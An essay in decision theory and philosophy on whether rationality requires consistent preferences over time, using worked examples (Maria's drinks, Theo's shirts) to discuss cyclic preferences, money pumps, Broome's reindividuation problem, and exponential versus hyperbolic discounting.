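# Whether rationality requires the same preferences at different times

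## When a preference is held and when its object occurs

A preference ranks one thing above another. The simplest theories of rational choice describe a person's preferences at a single moment of decision, but preferences can change. Someone may save all year for a holiday and in June prefer a new kitchen, or give up at forty the career she worked for at twenty. Writers in ethics, economics and decision theory (the study of how people choose and how they should) disagree considerably about whether rationality requires her to keep the same preferences. Some of the difficulty goes away once we distinguish the time when she holds a preference from the time when its object occurs, since the two can vary separately.

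At seven in the morning, Maria is thinking about what to drink at eight in the evening. Seven in the morning is the time of evaluation, $t$, when she has the preference. Eight in the evening is part of what the preference is about. "Tea at eight in the evening" is a dated outcome, which is a state or reward together with the date $s$ at which it occurs. The two dates can differ, and $s$ can even be earlier than $t$, since people have preferences about how yesterday went. For rewards that arrive at different dates, *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) gives a person a family of preferences, one for each time of evaluation, and writes $t$ as a subscript. So $a \succ_t b$ means that at $t$ she prefers $a$ to $b$.

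Now let Maria have two cups a day, one at 8:00 and one at 20:00. At 7:00 she wants coffee for breakfast, and she wants tea in the evening because coffee would keep her awake:

$$(\text{coffee},\ 8{:}00) \succ_{7:00} (\text{tea},\ 8{:}00), \qquad (\text{tea},\ 20{:}00) \succ_{7:00} (\text{coffee},\ 20{:}00).$$

The left and right halves of that line have different dates inside $s$ but the same $t$. Maria has both preferences at once, and they concern different cups, so the difference between them does not reflect any change in her.

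Next, keep the cup and let the day go by. At 7:00 she prefers tea at 20:00. At 19:00 she would rather have coffee at 20:00:

$$(\text{tea},\ 20{:}00) \succ_{7:00} (\text{coffee},\ 20{:}00), \qquad (\text{coffee},\ 20{:}00) \succ_{19:00} (\text{tea},\ 20{:}00).$$

Here Maria's two opposite preferences are about what should be in the same cup on the same date, so she has changed her preference about the same thing.

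Finally, both dates can move together. A waiter asks Maria at 7:00 what she would like in an hour, and she answers coffee. He asks again at 19:00, and she answers tea. He can't infer that she changed her mind, because her answers concern different cups, one at 8:00 and one at 20:00. She would give the same answers if she had planned at dawn to have coffee and then tea and had never wavered. Nor could he infer from two identical answers that her preferences had stayed the same. If she had made that plan but by 19:00 had come to prefer coffee for the evening too, she would answer coffee both times.

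Economists have a separate term for preferences that stay the same under each of these shifts. Preferences are stationary if, at one time of evaluation, delaying both rewards equally doesn't change their ranking. They are time-consistent if the ranking of the same dated outcomes doesn't change as $t$ changes, and time-invariant if only the delay matters, not the calendar date. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed experiments to distinguish these properties in people's actual choices. *Time consistency and stationarity* uses an example about wine to show that the properties differ. The drinker's ranking changes with the date of the wine, but he never disagrees with his future self about whether to have wine on day 10.

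### Preference, indifference and cycles

To strictly prefer $a$ to $b$, written $a \succ b$, is to rank $a$ above $b$, and to be indifferent between them, written $a \sim b$, is to rank them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats four properties as part of the meaning of these terms: if $a \succ b$, then not $b \succ a$; if $a \sim b$, then $b \sim a$; everything is indifferent to itself; and nobody is indifferent between two things while strictly preferring one of them.

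The one-direction rule shows why the subscript matters. Without the subscript, Maria prefers tea at 20:00 to coffee at 20:00 and also prefers coffee at 20:00 to tea at 20:00, which is a contradiction. The subscript makes the rule apply separately to each time of evaluation, so Maria satisfies it at both 7:00 and 19:00.

Transitivity is a further, more controversial condition, which requires that whoever prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ also prefers $A$ to $C$. The following case is a problem for the corresponding condition on indifference. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee stand in a row, the first with no sugar, the second with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a person who takes her coffee without sugar may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first to the last.

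Strict preferences can be cyclic, as when somebody prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, all at one time of evaluation. A sensible person might have such preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Jay, who has three job offers. Job $A$ is fascinating and badly paid, job $B$ is fairly interesting with decent pay, and job $C$ is dull and very well paid. He prefers $A$ to $B$ because the gap in pay is too small to make him give up the more interesting work, and he prefers $B$ to $C$ for the same reason. But the gap in pay between $A$ and $C$ is large enough that he prefers $C$ to $A$.

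Jay has all three preferences this afternoon, so they form a cycle. Maria might prefer tea to coffee on Monday, coffee to cocoa on Tuesday, and cocoa to tea on Wednesday. If she changes her mind between days, so that she can rank the three drinks consistently on each day, she has no cyclic preferences, even if she can be criticized on other grounds.

If transitivity is a requirement, it is therefore a synchronic one, which concerns the attitudes a person has at one moment. A diachronic requirement concerns how her attitudes at different moments relate. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, contrasts two rules. "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" is diachronic. "Follow through on the plans you currently believe you made yesterday" is synchronic, because a person can check whether she complies by looking only at what she now believes and intends. Doody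 defines a requirement as irreducibly diachronic when someone can break it without breaking any synchronic requirement.

Maria's change of mind about the evening cup is a case of this kind. Her preferences are in order both at 7:00 and at 19:00. If something is wrong with her, an irreducibly diachronic requirement has to account for it, and some philosophers, most famously Brian Hedden, deny that there are any. *Time-slice rationality* locates rationality in the momentary stages of a person rather than in the person who persists through time. Hedden's motive is the modest idea that being rational means doing what makes sense from one's own perspective, and what Maria wanted twelve hours ago may not be part of her perspective now.

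### New information and new wants

A change of ranking at a fixed $s$ need not mean that a person wants anything new. Maria plans at breakfast to walk home that evening without an umbrella. At noon she reads a forecast of rain, and now she prefers to carry one. Suppose carrying the umbrella causes her 1 unit of annoyance and a soaking causes her 5. When she takes the chance of rain to be one in ten, the expected annoyance of going without is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, which is less than 1, so she prefers to leave the umbrella behind. When she takes the chance to be seven in ten, a soaking would still cause 5 units and carrying the umbrella 1, but the expected annoyance of going without rises to 3.5, so she prefers to take it.

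Richard Jeffrey's model of 1977 makes the idea exact for the case in which somebody becomes certain of a thing she was unsure about. Each complete way the world might be has a fixed utility for her. The utility $U(X)$ of a proposition $X$ is the average over all the worlds in which $X$ is true, with the more probable worlds weighing more. When she learns $A$, her new utility for $X$ is

$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X),$$

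that is, her old utility for $X$ and $A$ together. So in a sense she had the new ranking all along, in conditional form. Suppose Maria wanted tea this evening only because coffee keeps her awake, and then learns that the café serves decaffeinated coffee after six. She switches to coffee, and the Maria of 7:00 would have told her to.

Other changes are fundamental. They alter what a person wants for its own sake, rather than preferences she derives from other preferences and her beliefs. For example, she gets tired of her usual mustard and starts to like another brand better. A change is merely informational when the old preferences, together with a new belief, justify the new ranking. Learning something can also cause a fundamental change. A man who hears that his brother has drowned may lose his love of sailing, even though the news did not show him that sailing was a worse way of getting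 something he already wanted.

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists could explain addiction, habits, fashions and the effects of advertising without any fundamental change in preferences, using only changes in information, or more precisely in prices and incomes. Economists largely adopted this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives some reasons to doubt it. Models like Jeffrey's work only on rather strong assumptions, including that the utilities of worlds are fixed. What people seek also varies with blood sugar, hormones and age. And most adults no longer care for games they loved as children, but it would be odd to explain this by a discovery about the games. This doubt seems right, though it leaves open how many everyday reversals are fundamental, which is often hard to tell from outside.

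The distinction matters because cases in which new information changes a preference are easy to judge. Hardly anybody thinks that rationality requires Maria to ignore the forecast. It is harder to judge cases in which her ranking changes even though the dated outcome and all her relevant information stay the same.

### Two tests

Arguments that rationality requires something of a person's preferences mostly rely on one of two tests. The first is to look for a loss, on the idea that violating a genuine requirement should leave a person worse off by her own standards, whatever her tastes are.

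Ending up worse off does not by itself make a person irrational. Doody uses the term "diachronic misfortune" for cases where someone's sequence of actions turns out worse, by her own standards, than another sequence that was open to her. He uses a game show to show that this can happen to anyone. A contestant slightly prefers a holiday on a ranch to a cruise. One holiday is in box A and the other is in box B, and she knows there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch is in B. She has to put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes before she learns which holiday is where, so she puts it in B. The ranch turns out to be in A, so she takes A and loses the voucher. She could have had both the ranch and the voucher if she had put the voucher in A, but she has done nothing irrational.

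So the test has to require a *sure* loss, one that follows from her preferences whatever happens. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her with what she had at first and less money, though she prefers each trade when it is offered.

Whether someone does badly by her own lights is harder to judge when her preferences change, because the standard changes with them. If Maria ordered tea in the morning and wishes at 19:00 that she had ordered coffee, she has done badly by her evening preferences but well by her morning ones, and it is not obvious which should count. The test is more reliable where both sets of preferences agree, as they would about money that she paid for nothing.

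The other test is whether the attitudes conflict, regardless of any losses. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes structural requirements, which concern whether a person's attitudes cohere, from substantive ones, which concern whether she has good reasons for them. Preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is incoherent. Preferring apples to oranges for no reason is not incoherent, though it may be a substantive fault.

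Jay's preferences among the three jobs are incoherent even before any money changes hands. Whichever job he picks, he prefers another to it, so his preferences can't guide his choice. A critic can reply that people have real preferences about which lottery ticket wins, and those don't guide a choice either. Donald Davidson went further and compared preference to length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring a length meant, and he thought the same was true of "preferred to". On his view, someone with cyclic preferences hardly has preferences at all.

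The test of coherence gives a less clear result across time. At 19:00 Maria wants the opposite of what she wanted at 7:00, but she never wants both at once. Two friends may disagree about coffee without either being irrational, and Hedden thinks that Maria at two times of day is relevantly like two friends, at least for the purposes of rationality. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes Hedden's principle of Impartiality, on which a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role in determining what she ought rationally to think and do as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Those who believe in diachronic requirements have to explain why a person's own past attitudes count differently from other people's attitudes.

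Some preferences pass both tests and still seem wrong. Podgorski imagines a Garfield who hates pain on Mondays so much that he would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic next Monday. He is consistent, and he loses nothing by his own standards. Calling him irrational requires the substantive claim that the day of the week is no reason to care more about a pain. Anyone who agrees with David Hume that basic desires need no reasons will reject that claim.

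Maria's example leaves open three questions that need harder cases than hers. Does her preference at 7:00 commit her to anything at 19:00, when she no longer has it? If she can have a better breakfast only by accepting a worse evening, how should she combine her preferences about the two times, and may she give the nearer cup more weight merely because it is nearer? And if she swaps tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa, and cocoa for tea again, is she irrational, or has she simply ended up with the drink she started with?

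## Green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays

Theo likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays. He owns one shirt at a time, and a neighbour will always swap it for one of the other colour for a dollar. So he pays a dollar every Saturday to change from red to green, and another every Monday to change back. After a year he has spent about $104 and is wearing a red shirt, as he was at the start.

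fbacus, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, came up with the essentials of this case in a discussion under *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post that the blogger nostalgebraist published on 11 May 2025. Theo looks a little like the victim of a money pump, since every Monday he is back in red and two dollars poorer. But his preferences are in order. At every time of evaluation $t$ he has these two:

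$$(\text{green},\ \text{Saturday}) \succ_t (\text{red},\ \text{Saturday}), \qquad (\text{red},\ \text{Monday}) \succ_t (\text{green},\ \text{Monday}).$$

Theo prefers to wear green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays. Like Maria's preferences about her morning and evening cups, these preferences concern different times, and Theo has both of them all week. He never changes his mind, even if he says "I'd rather be in green now" on Saturday and "I'd rather be in red now" on Monday.

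He also benefits from the swaps he pays for. Suppose a weekend in green is worth $3 to him, five weekdays in red are worth $5, and the wrong colour is worth nothing. Wearing red all week is then worth $5, and wearing green all week is worth $3. If he swaps, he gets $8 of benefit and pays $2, which leaves him with $6, more than he gets from wearing either colour all week.

The man in the original example is willing to pay $1 for each swap, but strictly speaking, this doesn't show that swapping back and forth leaves him better off. If a weekend in green were worth only $1.50 to Theo, the Saturday swap would seem worthwhile on its own. But it would leave him in the wrong shirt on Monday, when he would gladly pay another dollar to change back. He would end the week with $4.50 of value instead of the $5 he could have had by staying in red. Even then, nothing would be wrong with his preferences,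 but he would have to think about the whole week before he paid.

In a different case, Theo's preferences are all about which shirt he wears next Monday. He prefers red to green, green to yellow, and yellow to red. On Thursday afternoon he holds a ticket for a red shirt on Monday, and a dealer makes him three offers.

| Trade | Theo gives up | Theo gets | Why he agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red ticket | yellow ticket | for Monday he prefers yellow to red |
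| 2 | yellow ticket | green ticket | for Monday he prefers green to yellow |
| 3 | green ticket and one dollar | red ticket | for Monday he prefers red to green, by more than a dollar's worth |

Theo now holds a ticket for a red shirt on Monday, which he had before the dealer arrived, and he is a dollar poorer. Assume, with fbacus, that he cares only about which colour he wears on which day and about having more money rather than less. Then by his own standards he would have done better to refuse all three offers. His weekly dollars bought him weekends in green, but this one bought him nothing. The three trades could take place within a minute, and his preferences don't change while he makes them, so he can't blame the loss on a change of mind. (nostalgebraist would object that anyone able to plan ahead would see the third trade coming, but that is an objection to money pumps in general.)

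### Whole histories as the objects of preference

nostalgebraist's post draws states of the world as letters and preferences as arrows between them, with the rule that the letters capture everything the agent cares about. Suppose the arrows run in a circle, from A through B and C and back to A. Somebody who goes all the way round has lost nothing, he argues, because she is in A again and nothing else matters to her. If she has less money than before and minds this, then she is not in A again, and whoever drew the diagram left the money out.

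fbacus thinks the letters stand for the wrong sort of thing. Strictly, people have preferences among world-histories. A world-history is a complete course of events, past and future, down to the last detail, and the state of the world at one moment is only a part of it. Rationality does not require someone who would rather have one state than another on one date to feel the same about a later date. So Theo has no ranking of green and red as such. He ranks histories in which he wears green on a given Saturday above histories that are otherwise the same in which he wears red. As for the agent who goes contentedly round A, B and C for ever, she may simply like that peculiar history better than the others, even if she pays at every turn, and her ranking of histories need not have a cycle in it.

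Nobody has views about the position of every particle in 10,000 BC, so in practice we group histories together. "Theo wears red next Monday and has $1,000" is true in a vast number of histories, and the set of those histories can count as a single outcome. According to fbacus, philosophers who work on decision theory commonly understand outcomes this way.

Another commenter under the post wrote down how preferences among such sets could follow from preferences among their members. If $E$ is a set of histories and $\omega$ is a single history, then

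$$U(E)=\sum_{\omega\in E}P(\omega\mid E)\,U(\omega).$$

This is the weighted average from Jeffrey's model. Suppose Theo also wants green on public holidays, and thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that next Monday is one. If the right colour has a utility of 1 and the wrong colour 0, "red next Monday" has a utility of 0.98 and "green next Monday" 0.02. He prefers red for next Monday, although the set includes some histories in which he would want green. His preference about Monday is a kind of summary of these histories, and he would revise it if he looked at a calendar.

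### Whether the view leaves anything to forbid

nostalgebraist didn't accept this. His main complaint was that it makes nonsense of some of the best-known arguments in decision theory. A money pump involves a person who makes several decisions in a row while her preferences stay put. So does a diachronic Dutch book, in which a bookmaker offers somebody bets at different times, she finds each of them acceptable, and together they lose her money whatever happens. If choices in sequence were not what decision theory is about, people would have dismissed both arguments as a misunderstanding of the subject, and probably nobody would have put them forward. Since many people take them seriously, he concludes that either the theory is not about whole histories or decision theorists are confused about what it is about.

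Theo's tickets are a good answer to this. Each trade changes which history will come about, and the history he ends up with differs from the one in which he went home early by a dollar and some trading. The answer assumes only that the trading itself makes no difference to what Theo wants. If he loved haggling, he might prefer the history with three trades to the one with none, and the dollar would have paid for an afternoon he enjoyed. For most people and most trades, the assumption seems safe. fbacus also considers a person who enjoys paying to go round in circles. If she can choose between spending some future period that way and spending it in other ways, and her preferences among these options are cyclic, a dealer can exploit her after all.

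nostalgebraist also finds the view remote from real decisions. Outside science fiction he will never face two options that each specify the rest of his life up to his death, and he wouldn't know how to choose if he did. He has no immediate sense of preferring one whole life to another. He would have to calculate it from how he feels about particular events at particular times, and those feelings are the preferences he actually uses. fbacus replies that indifference takes care of the surplus detail. Hardly anyone has feelings about whether they get $100 in a universe that was in one condition five billion years ago or $100 in a universe that was in another. But people can tell that they don't care, and they can tell it as easily as they can tell that they prefer $100 to $10.

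That deals with the detail, but not with the question of which preferences come first. nostalgebraist may well be right about that, and the example somewhat supports him. Theo has one preference for Saturdays and another for Mondays, and he values his week by adding up the values of its days. But adding up doesn't always work. Suppose he gets bored with any colour after three days. Then how much he wants red on Thursday depends on what he wore on Tuesday and Wednesday, so he can't rank Thursday's shirts on their own. A description of what he wants has to cover a stretch of history, though a week or two is probably enough.

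The objection that seems hardest to answer is that, on this view, almost no preferences count as irrational. If people rank whole histories, the theory treats each history as a label such as "A" and ignores its content. Someone could want things at each moment that bore no relation to what she wanted for the moment before, and nothing in the theory would make her irrational. The theory would consist only of a set of labels, a relation on the set, and perhaps an argument about whether the relation should be transitive. nostalgebraist calls this "dull, trivial, and unmotivated mathematics".

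Another commenter under *a confusion about preference orderings* made a similar point about AI, arguing that it is trivial to say an AI "has a utility function" unless the function ranges over something like the state of the world at a certain time in the future. Without that restriction, any behaviour, however erratic, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history containing it and 0 to every other history. So the commenter takes the standard case of a circular preference to be about which of three states the world should be in at a single future time. Theo's preferences about Monday fit that description.

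fbacus concedes that money pumps work only against people whose preferences have some extra structure, people who care about things like colours and money and don't care about the sequence of trades. Realistic agents have that structure, the reply goes, so the restricted result is still important. This is true, but it gives away quite a lot. The case against cycles now depends on what a person happens to care about. If Theo declares that he does care about the sequence, this reply gives no reason why he shouldn't, and anybody with cyclic preferences can make the same declaration.

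### Describing a cycle away

Sometimes a declaration of this kind is plainly right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts an example by Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses between two desserts and her host eats the other. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But she takes the small apple over the big one, because taking the big one would be rude. Her choices go in a circle, but there is nothing wrong with them. "Eating the big apple" is a bad description of the outcome because it leaves out what her host eats, which she cares about.

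John Broome discusses a harder case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). If Maurice has to choose between staying at home and going to Rome, he stays at home. Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome. Between mountaineering and home he goes mountaineering, since he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay in. Write $H$, $R$ and $M$ for home, Rome and mountaineering, and his preferences seem to be $H \succ R \succ M \succ H$. But Maurice can say that staying at home is really two outcomes, staying at home when he could have gone to Rome ($H_R$) and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering ($H_M$). Then he has

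$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M,$$

and the cycle has gone.

But anyone can do this. Theo can say that wearing red when he could have worn green is a different option from wearing red when he could have worn yellow. He then prefers red-rather-than-green to green, green to yellow, and yellow to red-rather-than-yellow, which is a consistent order. The same method works for any cycle if we label each option with its alternative. Three colours make three pairs, so there are six labelled options, and each appears in only one choice. Transitivity constrains preferences only when two comparisons share an option, and here none do. If people may divide up outcomes however they like, transitivity rules nothing out, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

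*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) considers the same move as a way to avoid being money-pumped. Theo could have kept his original red ticket for nothing, so he could refuse the dealer's last offer on the grounds that getting a red ticket for a dollar is now worse than having a green one. He would then keep his dollar while still insisting that he prefers red to green.

Broome responds by restricting how outcomes may be described. He counts two outcomes as distinct if and only if some difference between them would justify a preference. (He also offers an alternative, on which people may divide outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent wherever the difference gives no reason for a preference.) Maurice then has no cycle if it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward, because $H_R$ and $H_M$ are different outcomes. Otherwise they are the same outcome and his preferences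 are cyclic. It is hard to see why it should matter to Theo, once he is wearing red, that he could have worn yellow, so his preferences probably are cyclic.

Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, on which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and answers a possible objection that such a rule leads to contradiction. A person can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, so perhaps rationality requires her to be indifferent each time. One lump would then be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one and three would be different outcomes because she can tell them apart. Gustafsson replies that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, while a cup with two doesn't.

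He also uses the rule to fill a gap in the case against cycles like Maurice's. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to $H_R$, which would put him back in a cycle. No dealer could exploit this, because nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and $H_R$, which is staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. But Maurice may reasonably care about the alternative only because it affects whether he is being a coward. So under the rule, $H_R$ counts as the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward, which somebody could offer him as an alternative to mountaineering.

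Broome intends his answer to create a problem for many followers of Hume, who hold that rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with each other. They can't accept a rule that some differences don't justify a preference, because it condemns individual preferences however well they fit with the rest. Broome argues that these moderate Humeans must therefore either give up Hume or admit that, on their view, rationality allows any pattern of preferences among things a person could actually choose between.

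The rule may make more than Theo's cycle irrational. The original example gives no reason for wanting green at weekends. Compare a history in which Theo wears green on Saturday and red on Monday with one in which he wears red on Saturday and green on Monday. If his office expects red, the two differ in a way that matters. But suppose he has no such reason, and the mere day of the week can't justify a preference, as critics of Podgorski's Garfield would say of his horror of pain on Mondays. Then by Broome's rule the two histories are the same outcome, and Theo, who would pay to have one rather than the other, prefers something to itself. His preference for green at weekends and red on weekdays, which looked harmless, would therefore be irrational too. If one replies that liking green at weekends is reason enough, then liking red-rather-than-green ought to be reason enough as well, and the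 emptiness problem returns.

James Dreier objected in 1996 that Broome's rule is stricter than necessary. He would ask Maurice whether he chooses the mountains over staying at home because he cares how that choice relates to that alternative. If he does, his preferences are fine. If he hadn't noticed that they went in a circle, or noticed and didn't care, they are irrational. The test is whether Maurice would rank $H_R$ above mountaineering in a thought experiment, even though he could never face that choice.

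Mamou agrees that Broome asks too much but thinks Dreier's test is flawed. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed in her own country makes her homesick. She would prefer skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer, so she fails the test, though she seems no less reasonable than Maurice. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that the description of a choice captures what is relevant to the person, and it can't also be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. That requires a separate theory, which he thinks a moderate Humean can accept.

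This seems to be the better way to deal with Theo, because it makes the matter a question of fact: whether he minds, when he puts on the red shirt on Monday, what else he could have worn. If he would be just as happy whichever ticket he had turned down, then "red rather than yellow" misdescribes what he wants, and his preferences really are cyclic. If he does mind, his tastes are odd but consistent. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether he minds, and a man who has just lost a dollar has some incentive to say that he does. A person with strange enough concerns will also escape criticism, which Broome would not accept.

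Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, distinguishes two things called preference. Pairwise preferences are hypothetical choices, such as what Maurice would do if his only options were Rome and home. These can form a cycle even when the person is rational. Sobel argues that preferences in the strict sense, which are relations between a person's actual valuations, can't. His theory, world Bayesianism, has room for both. Maurice's case suggests how they fit together. His three hypothetical choices belong to three different situations, and the world in which he stays at home as a coward is different from the world in which he stays at home and merely misses Rome. He can value each of these worlds to a different degree, but if he values one world more than a second, and the second more than a third, he values the first more than the third.

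If this is right, Theo's values for three histories that differ only in Monday's shirt cannot run in a circle. He can still be disposed to give up red for yellow, yellow for green and green for red, which is all the dealer needs. But whatever values he puts on the three shirts, at least one of these trades gives him a ticket that he values no more than the one he hands over.

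## One hundred dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31

Theo's desire to wear green on Saturday is as strong on Wednesday as it is on Friday night. He cares about the date of a thing, not how long he has to wait for it. Most people do care about the wait. Suppose Maria can choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. She chooses the $110, because after waiting a month she may as well wait one more day. But on the thirtieth day, when she can have $100 at once or $110 the next day, she wants the $100. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that many people have this pair of preferences.

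The two outcomes are the same throughout, $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. Maria has reversed her ranking of them, but nothing she has learned in the meantime explains the change. The only difference is that the rewards are now closer.

Economists describe preferences like hers with a discount function, which gives each reward a weight according to its delay or its date. Let $D(k)$ be the weight of a reward that is $k$ days away, with $D(0)=1$, and let $u_s$ be the value that the reward on date $s$ has for Maria when she gets it. At time $t$, a whole series of rewards is then worth

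$$U_t=\sum_{s\ge t} D(s-t)\,u_s.$$

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced this discounted sum in 1937. He used the simplest weights, in which each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same discount factor $\delta$, so that $D(k)=\delta^k$. This is called exponential discounting, though computer scientists tend to call it geometric. Psychologists and economists who wanted to describe people like Maria turned to hyperbolic weights, such as $D(k)=1/(1+0.2k)$, which fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

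A third form, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, is a compromise between the two. It gives a reward today its full weight and a reward $k$ periods later the weight $\beta\delta^k$, where $\beta$ is a number below 1. It is exponential except for one extra drop between today and the next period. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to model generations that care about their descendants, though less than about themselves, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in 1997.

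If we treat dollars as units of value, Maria's two rewards come out as follows.

| Weight for a delay of $k$ days | $100, seen from day 0 | $110, seen from day 0 | $100, seen from day 30 | $110, seen from day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(1+0.2k)$ | 14.29 | 15.28 | 100 | 91.67 |
| $0.7\times 0.95^k$ (1 when $k=0$) | 15.02 | 15.70 | 100 | 73.15 |
| $0.95^k$ | 21.46 | 22.43 | 100 | 104.50 |
| $0.90^k$ | 4.24 | 4.20 | 100 | 99.00 |

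With hyperbolic weights, Maria prefers the $110 at first but switches to the $100 as day 30 approaches. The extra day's wait reduces the weight by less than 3 per cent when it is a month away, but by a sixth when it starts now. A reduction of more than one eleventh outweighs the extra $10. She is indifferent on day 25, when both rewards are worth 50 to her, and prefers the $100 after that. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, she intends to wait for the $110 through day 29 and changes her mind only on day 30.

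If Maria discounts by a constant factor, she never changes her mind. With a factor of 0.95 she always prefers to wait for the $110, and with 0.90 she always prefers the $100. A factor of 0.90 makes her rather impatient, but equally so on day 0 and day 30.

### Why the factor has to be constant

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked when someone who makes the best plan she can today will still want to follow it later, if everything turns out as she expected. The person has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period and is free to reconsider as she goes along. Strotz concluded that she will usually abandon the plan, and that if the weights depend only on delay, she will keep to it under just one kind of discount function.

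Two rewards are enough to show why. Maria can have $x$ on date $s$ or a larger amount $y$ on date $s+1$. At time $t$ the first is $k=s-t$ days away, so she prefers to wait exactly when $D(k+1)\,y > D(k)\,x$, that is, when

$$\frac{D(k+1)}{D(k)} > \frac{x}{y}.$$

As the days pass, $k$ falls to zero while $x/y$ stays the same. With the hyperbolic weights, the ratio on the left is 0.97 when $k$ is 30 and 0.83 when $k$ is 0. She will therefore change her mind about any two rewards for which $x/y$ lies between those numbers, as $100/110$, about 0.91, does. Whenever the left-hand ratio differs between two delays, we can choose rewards for which $x/y$ lies between its two values, and she will reverse again. If she is never to reverse, whatever the rewards are, the left-hand ratio must be the same number $\delta$ for every $k$. Then $D(1)=\delta$, $D(2)=\delta^2$, and in general $D(k)=\delta^k$.

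Strotz proves this in continuous time, where the condition is that the logarithm of the weight changes at a constant rate. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so that someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between those two years would divide it the same way in 1957.

A person who doesn't discount at all also meets the condition, with $\delta=1$. So does someone who halves the value of everything for each day of delay. Strotz credits a Mr. Thore with pointing out that an inconsistent spender might behave more conservatively than a consistent one with a lower $\delta$. Time consistency is compatible with extreme impatience, and if there is something wrong with neglecting the future, we can't learn what it is from Strotz's theorem.

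### Weights that belong to dates

The proof requires the weights to depend only on delay. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next September 26. He may care about it more as the day gets nearer, or he may care about it because September 26 is his birthday. In the second case, the champagne matters as much to him in March as in August, so he has no reason to change his plans.

More generally, if the weight of a reward depends only on its date $s$, the time of evaluation $t$ doesn't appear in the calculation, so the ranking can't change as $t$ changes. This holds for any pattern of weights, even one that rises every weekend, doubles in the year someone turns sixty, or drops to zero after 2050.

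In *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, Drouhin (2019) considers a person who faces no uncertainty and values a course of consumption by adding up a value for each date. He shows that she is time-consistent if and only if the value at time $t$ of consuming $c$ on date $s$ has the form $\alpha(t)\,w(c,s)$, apart from terms that don't depend on what she consumes. The factor $\alpha(t)$ multiplies the value of every option she compares at $t$, so it never affects her choice. H. S. Burness proved a more limited version in 1976, which according to Drouhin received very little attention.

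One of his examples uses the weight $t/s$, where both dates count from a fixed starting point such as a person's birth. Suppose today is day 5 by Maria's count, so her two rewards fall on days 35 and 36. The $100 is now worth $100\times 5/35=14.29$ to her, and the $110 is worth $110\times 5/36=15.28$. These figures match the first row of the table because $5/(5+k)$ equals $1/(1+0.2k)$. But on day 35 the $110 has a weight of $35/36$ and is worth 106.94, more than the 100 she could take that day, so this time she waits.

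On the day of the offer, this Maria and the one who gives in have the same preferences about every reward at every future date, so nobody could tell them apart. In a month, the one who gives in will discount just as steeply as she does now, while this one will have become more patient. A hyperbolic curve measured at a single time is therefore not evidence of inconsistency. To find out whether people reverse their preferences, an experimenter has to ask the same people at two different times, as Halevy did.

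The risk of dying is a less artificial case. If Maria discounts a reward at age 80 by her chance of living to 80, then at age $t$ its weight is the chance that a newborn lives to 80 divided by the chance that a newborn lives to $t$. This has Drouhin's form. The risk of death rises with age, so her discount rate rises too, and her weights aren't exponential, but she never has to revise a plan because of them. Exponential weights correspond to a risk that is the same at every age, which is one of the justifications Lattimore and Hutter mention for using them.

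Drouhin goes further and calls the exponential form in Strotz's theorem a mathematical artefact. Strotz allowed the value of consumption to depend on its date, so that consumption on a birthday, for example, could be worth more. The weighted value $\delta^{s-t}u_s(c)$ then equals $\delta^{-t}$ multiplied by $\delta^s u_s(c)$, and $u_s(c)$ can grow with $s$ as fast as $\delta^s$ shrinks. Somebody could therefore satisfy Strotz's condition with a discount factor of 0.9 and still care equally about every day of her life. I think it is fairer to say that the exponential form has content only once we have decided which of her concerns count as concerns about delay.

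### Agents whose discounting changes with age

Lattimore and Hutter obtain much the same condition for artificial agents, which they model as choosing an action at each of an endless series of steps and receiving a reward for it. The environment may involve chance, and the agent may use a different discount function at every age. If $w_t(s)$ is the weight that an agent at step $t$ gives to a reward at step $s$, the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if for each $t$ there is a number $\alpha_t$ such that

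$$w_t(s)=\alpha_t\,w_1(s)\quad\text{for all } s\ge t.$$

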